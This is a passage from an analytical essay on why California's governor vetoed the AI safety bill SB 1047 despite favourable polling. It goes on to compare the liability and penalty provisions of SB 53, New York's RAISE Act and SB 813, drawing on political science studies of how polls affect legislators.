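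Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that the governor acted out of caution. Few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the industry, and a governor who heard many warnings that it would do damage might regard a veto as the safer choice. Lobbying could still have had a large influence, since a politician who can't judge a technical question has to rely on other people's judgment, and companies can afford to hire many lobbyists.

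Newsom's account supports Kousser's. He said that the decision on such a bill "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He also described watching two AI experts argue about the bill backstage at the conference and going back and forth with them. If he was serious, polls were at a disadvantage against people who could talk to him directly. But supporters reached him too. Elon Musk and many Hollywood figures backed the bill, so the number of famous advocates can't explain the result by itself.

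The available evidence does not settle which of these explanations is right, and several may be true. Under each of them, the polls were not decisive. On September 18, eleven days before the veto, Economic Security Project Action published its finding that 80 percent of voters wanted the governor to sign the bill, so he had time to consider that result.

### The possibility of an override

The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, although the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described this as difficult and rare. In the final Senate vote, the bill received 30 votes, more than the 27 needed for an override. In the Assembly, it received 48 votes, 6 short of the 54 needed, and 16 members did not vote.

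Lovely wrote that, on average, two thirds of each chamber had voted for the bill. The average is correct, but it combines 75 percent of the Senate with 60 percent of the Assembly. Even if both chambers had reached two thirds, members who had voted for the bill might not have been willing to defy a governor of their own party, who would decide on their other bills the next year.

### Whether voters would blame Newsom

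Transformer also wrote that voters had "indicated they would hold Newsom personally responsible" for a future AI catastrophe. The article does not name a survey or give a figure, and no poll with that finding appears to be publicly available with its full wording.

Such a finding would be hard to interpret anyway. A pollster who describes a disaster and a governor who vetoed a safety bill has already linked the two for respondents. After a real disaster, voters would have to remember the veto and believe that the bill would have helped. In the blackout example, Newsom's defenders could argue that the criminals would have found another model, or that the missing tests would have revealed nothing.

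A useful question would also test whether voters would blame Newsom for signing the bill. Half of the sample could read that he vetoed it and a catastrophe followed, and the other half that he signed it and a large AI company moved its jobs to Texas. If both groups blamed him about equally, the threat of blame would give him no clear reason to sign. He might then give more weight to the risk of a company leaving, which is more familiar than an AI catastrophe and more likely to happen while he is still in office.

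### Experiments on polls and legislators' votes

In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson reported an experiment testing whether polling changes what legislators do. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in the summer of 2008, and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

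Because the results went to randomly chosen legislators, the difference is good evidence that the information itself changed votes. The survey was also large enough to be useful at the district level, averaging about 150 people in each of New Mexico's 70 House districts, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points. A California poll with the same number of people per Assembly district would need over 12,000 respondents.

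The effect may not have spread beyond the legislators who received the poll results directly. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2014) reanalyzed the experiment to test whether legislators had passed the results on to colleagues, and estimated that the total effect was twice as large as originally reported. But a coding error had treated all the legislators as equally close in ideology. In his 2016 correction, Coppock found too little evidence to conclude that hearing about the results indirectly had changed anyone's vote. The correction does not affect the original finding about direct recipients.

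A later attempt was much less successful. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard showing opinion in their districts, based on a large national survey from 2016. Despite extensive efforts to reach them, only 11 percent opened it in the first experiment and 2.3 percent in the second. Those who opened it were no more accurate afterward about what their constituents thought.

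The results are compatible because Butler and Nickerson studied votes, whereas Kalla and Porter studied beliefs. The New Mexico legislators received a few numbers about an upcoming decision, while the dashboard covered many issues and busy legislators had to seek it out. At most about 260 legislators used it across both of Kalla and Porter's experiments, so a modest improvement in the accuracy of their beliefs would have been hard to detect.

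Like the New Mexico survey, the polls on SB 1047 covered a specific bill at the time of the vote. But they had no district results, and most came from groups that wanted a particular outcome. A legislator had good reason to discount them, particularly after seeing the 28 and 70 percent figures in the same newsletter. SB 1047 was also the subject of an intense national campaign, and one more poll probably had less influence on a legislator who had already heard from Pelosi, Musk and the Chamber.

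An independent group could have repeated the New Mexico experiment on SB 1047. The group would have needed to word its questions neutrally, complete at least 12,000 interviews, and randomly choose which Assembly members received their district's results before August 28. Because the Assembly has only 80 members, the experiment could have detected only a large effect on votes.

### How well politicians know what voters think

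Polls matter more because politicians are often badly wrong about their constituents' opinions. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, used 3,765 surveys of state legislators and candidates from 2012 and 2014 to compare politicians' estimates of opinion in their districts with survey-based measures. Politicians in both parties overestimated support for conservative positions, by more than 20 points on gun control. Republicans made the largest errors. In districts where most people favored same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average believed their constituents opposed it by three to one.

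The politicians' estimates were strongly correlated with actual opinion across districts, so they could tell more conservative districts from less conservative ones, but they placed all of them too far to the right. Politicians elsewhere also misjudge public opinion. In a comparison across four countries, elected politicians were hardly better than ordinary citizens at estimating public support for policies.

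Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians misjudge their districts partly because they treat the people who contact them as a fair sample. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to have contacted their member of the US House, and they were especially likely to contact Republicans. This evidence is suggestive, since the researchers did not vary who contacted politicians, and they note that the direction of the error could change over time.

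Nobody seems to have measured what California's politicians thought the public wanted on SB 1047. Newsom said the bill had "divided so many folks". The companies, researchers and politicians who were contacting him were divided, but the public was less so. Polls that gave both sides' arguments found leads of 37 to 40 points for the bill. Newsom may have been talking only about those contacting him, but if he took their disagreement as a sign of how voters felt, he made the kind of mistake that Broockman and Skovron describe.

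### Liability in SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would work with AI experts on new safeguards. The leaders of the resulting group included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. The group published its report in June 2025. Wiener based a second bill on the report, and Newsom signed that bill, SB 53 (the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*), in September 2025.

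SB 53 mainly requires transparency. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and keeps the plan for CalCompute.

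SB 53 omits most of SB 1047's liability provisions, including the general duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and the provision for damages. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Lawmakers reduced it from $10 million in an earlier draft to meet opponents' concerns. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a newly trained model would have been at least about $10 million.

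SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because the state can seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own framework or fails to publish a required document, even if nobody has been hurt. In the earlier example, a whistleblower reveals in spring 2026 that managers skipped the hacking tests their company had promised. The final text of SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for a court order, but collecting a penalty would have required an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the state could seek up to $1 million at once if the company's published framework had promised the tests.

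The state could seek much less under SB 53 after the blackout. The $600 million of damage would not count as a catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Its cyberattack provision also covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and in the example criminals carry out the attack themselves. The state could still seek the $1 million for the skipped tests, compared with up to $20 million plus damages under SB 1047.

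The utility and its customers could still sue under ordinary negligence law. Kohler and Klaus (2024) argue in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that SB 1047 would mostly have clarified what that law already required of AI developers, while giving the state more power to enforce it. SB 53 might help such lawsuits indirectly, because the utility's lawyers could compare a company's conduct with its published promises.

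The Assembly privacy committee's explanation of SB 53 attributes the bill's design to the expert group's report, SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act, and describes the later changes as concessions to opponents. Its discussion of SB 1047 and the veto does not mention the polls. As enacted, SB 53 includes some enforcement before harm, which 69 percent had wanted in AIPI's August 2024 polling, but not the liability for catastrophic harm that 80 percent had supported.

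### New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 813

New York's penalties shrank in a similar way. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with penalties of up to $10 million for a developer's first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that cut the limits to $1 million and $3 million. As in California, the act lets the state sue but gives victims no new legal claim.

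California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took the opposite approach to liability. In its original form, private organizations approved by the state would have certified AI models, and certification would have given developers a defense in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Careful developers would have been more certain of what the law required, but injured people would have had more difficulty winning lawsuits if the certifier had missed a problem. In the closest poll result, from January 2026, AIPI found 58 percent support for reducing the liability of developers that tested their models. But that proposal also made companies easier to sue if they failed the tests, so the result doesn't show support for SB 813.
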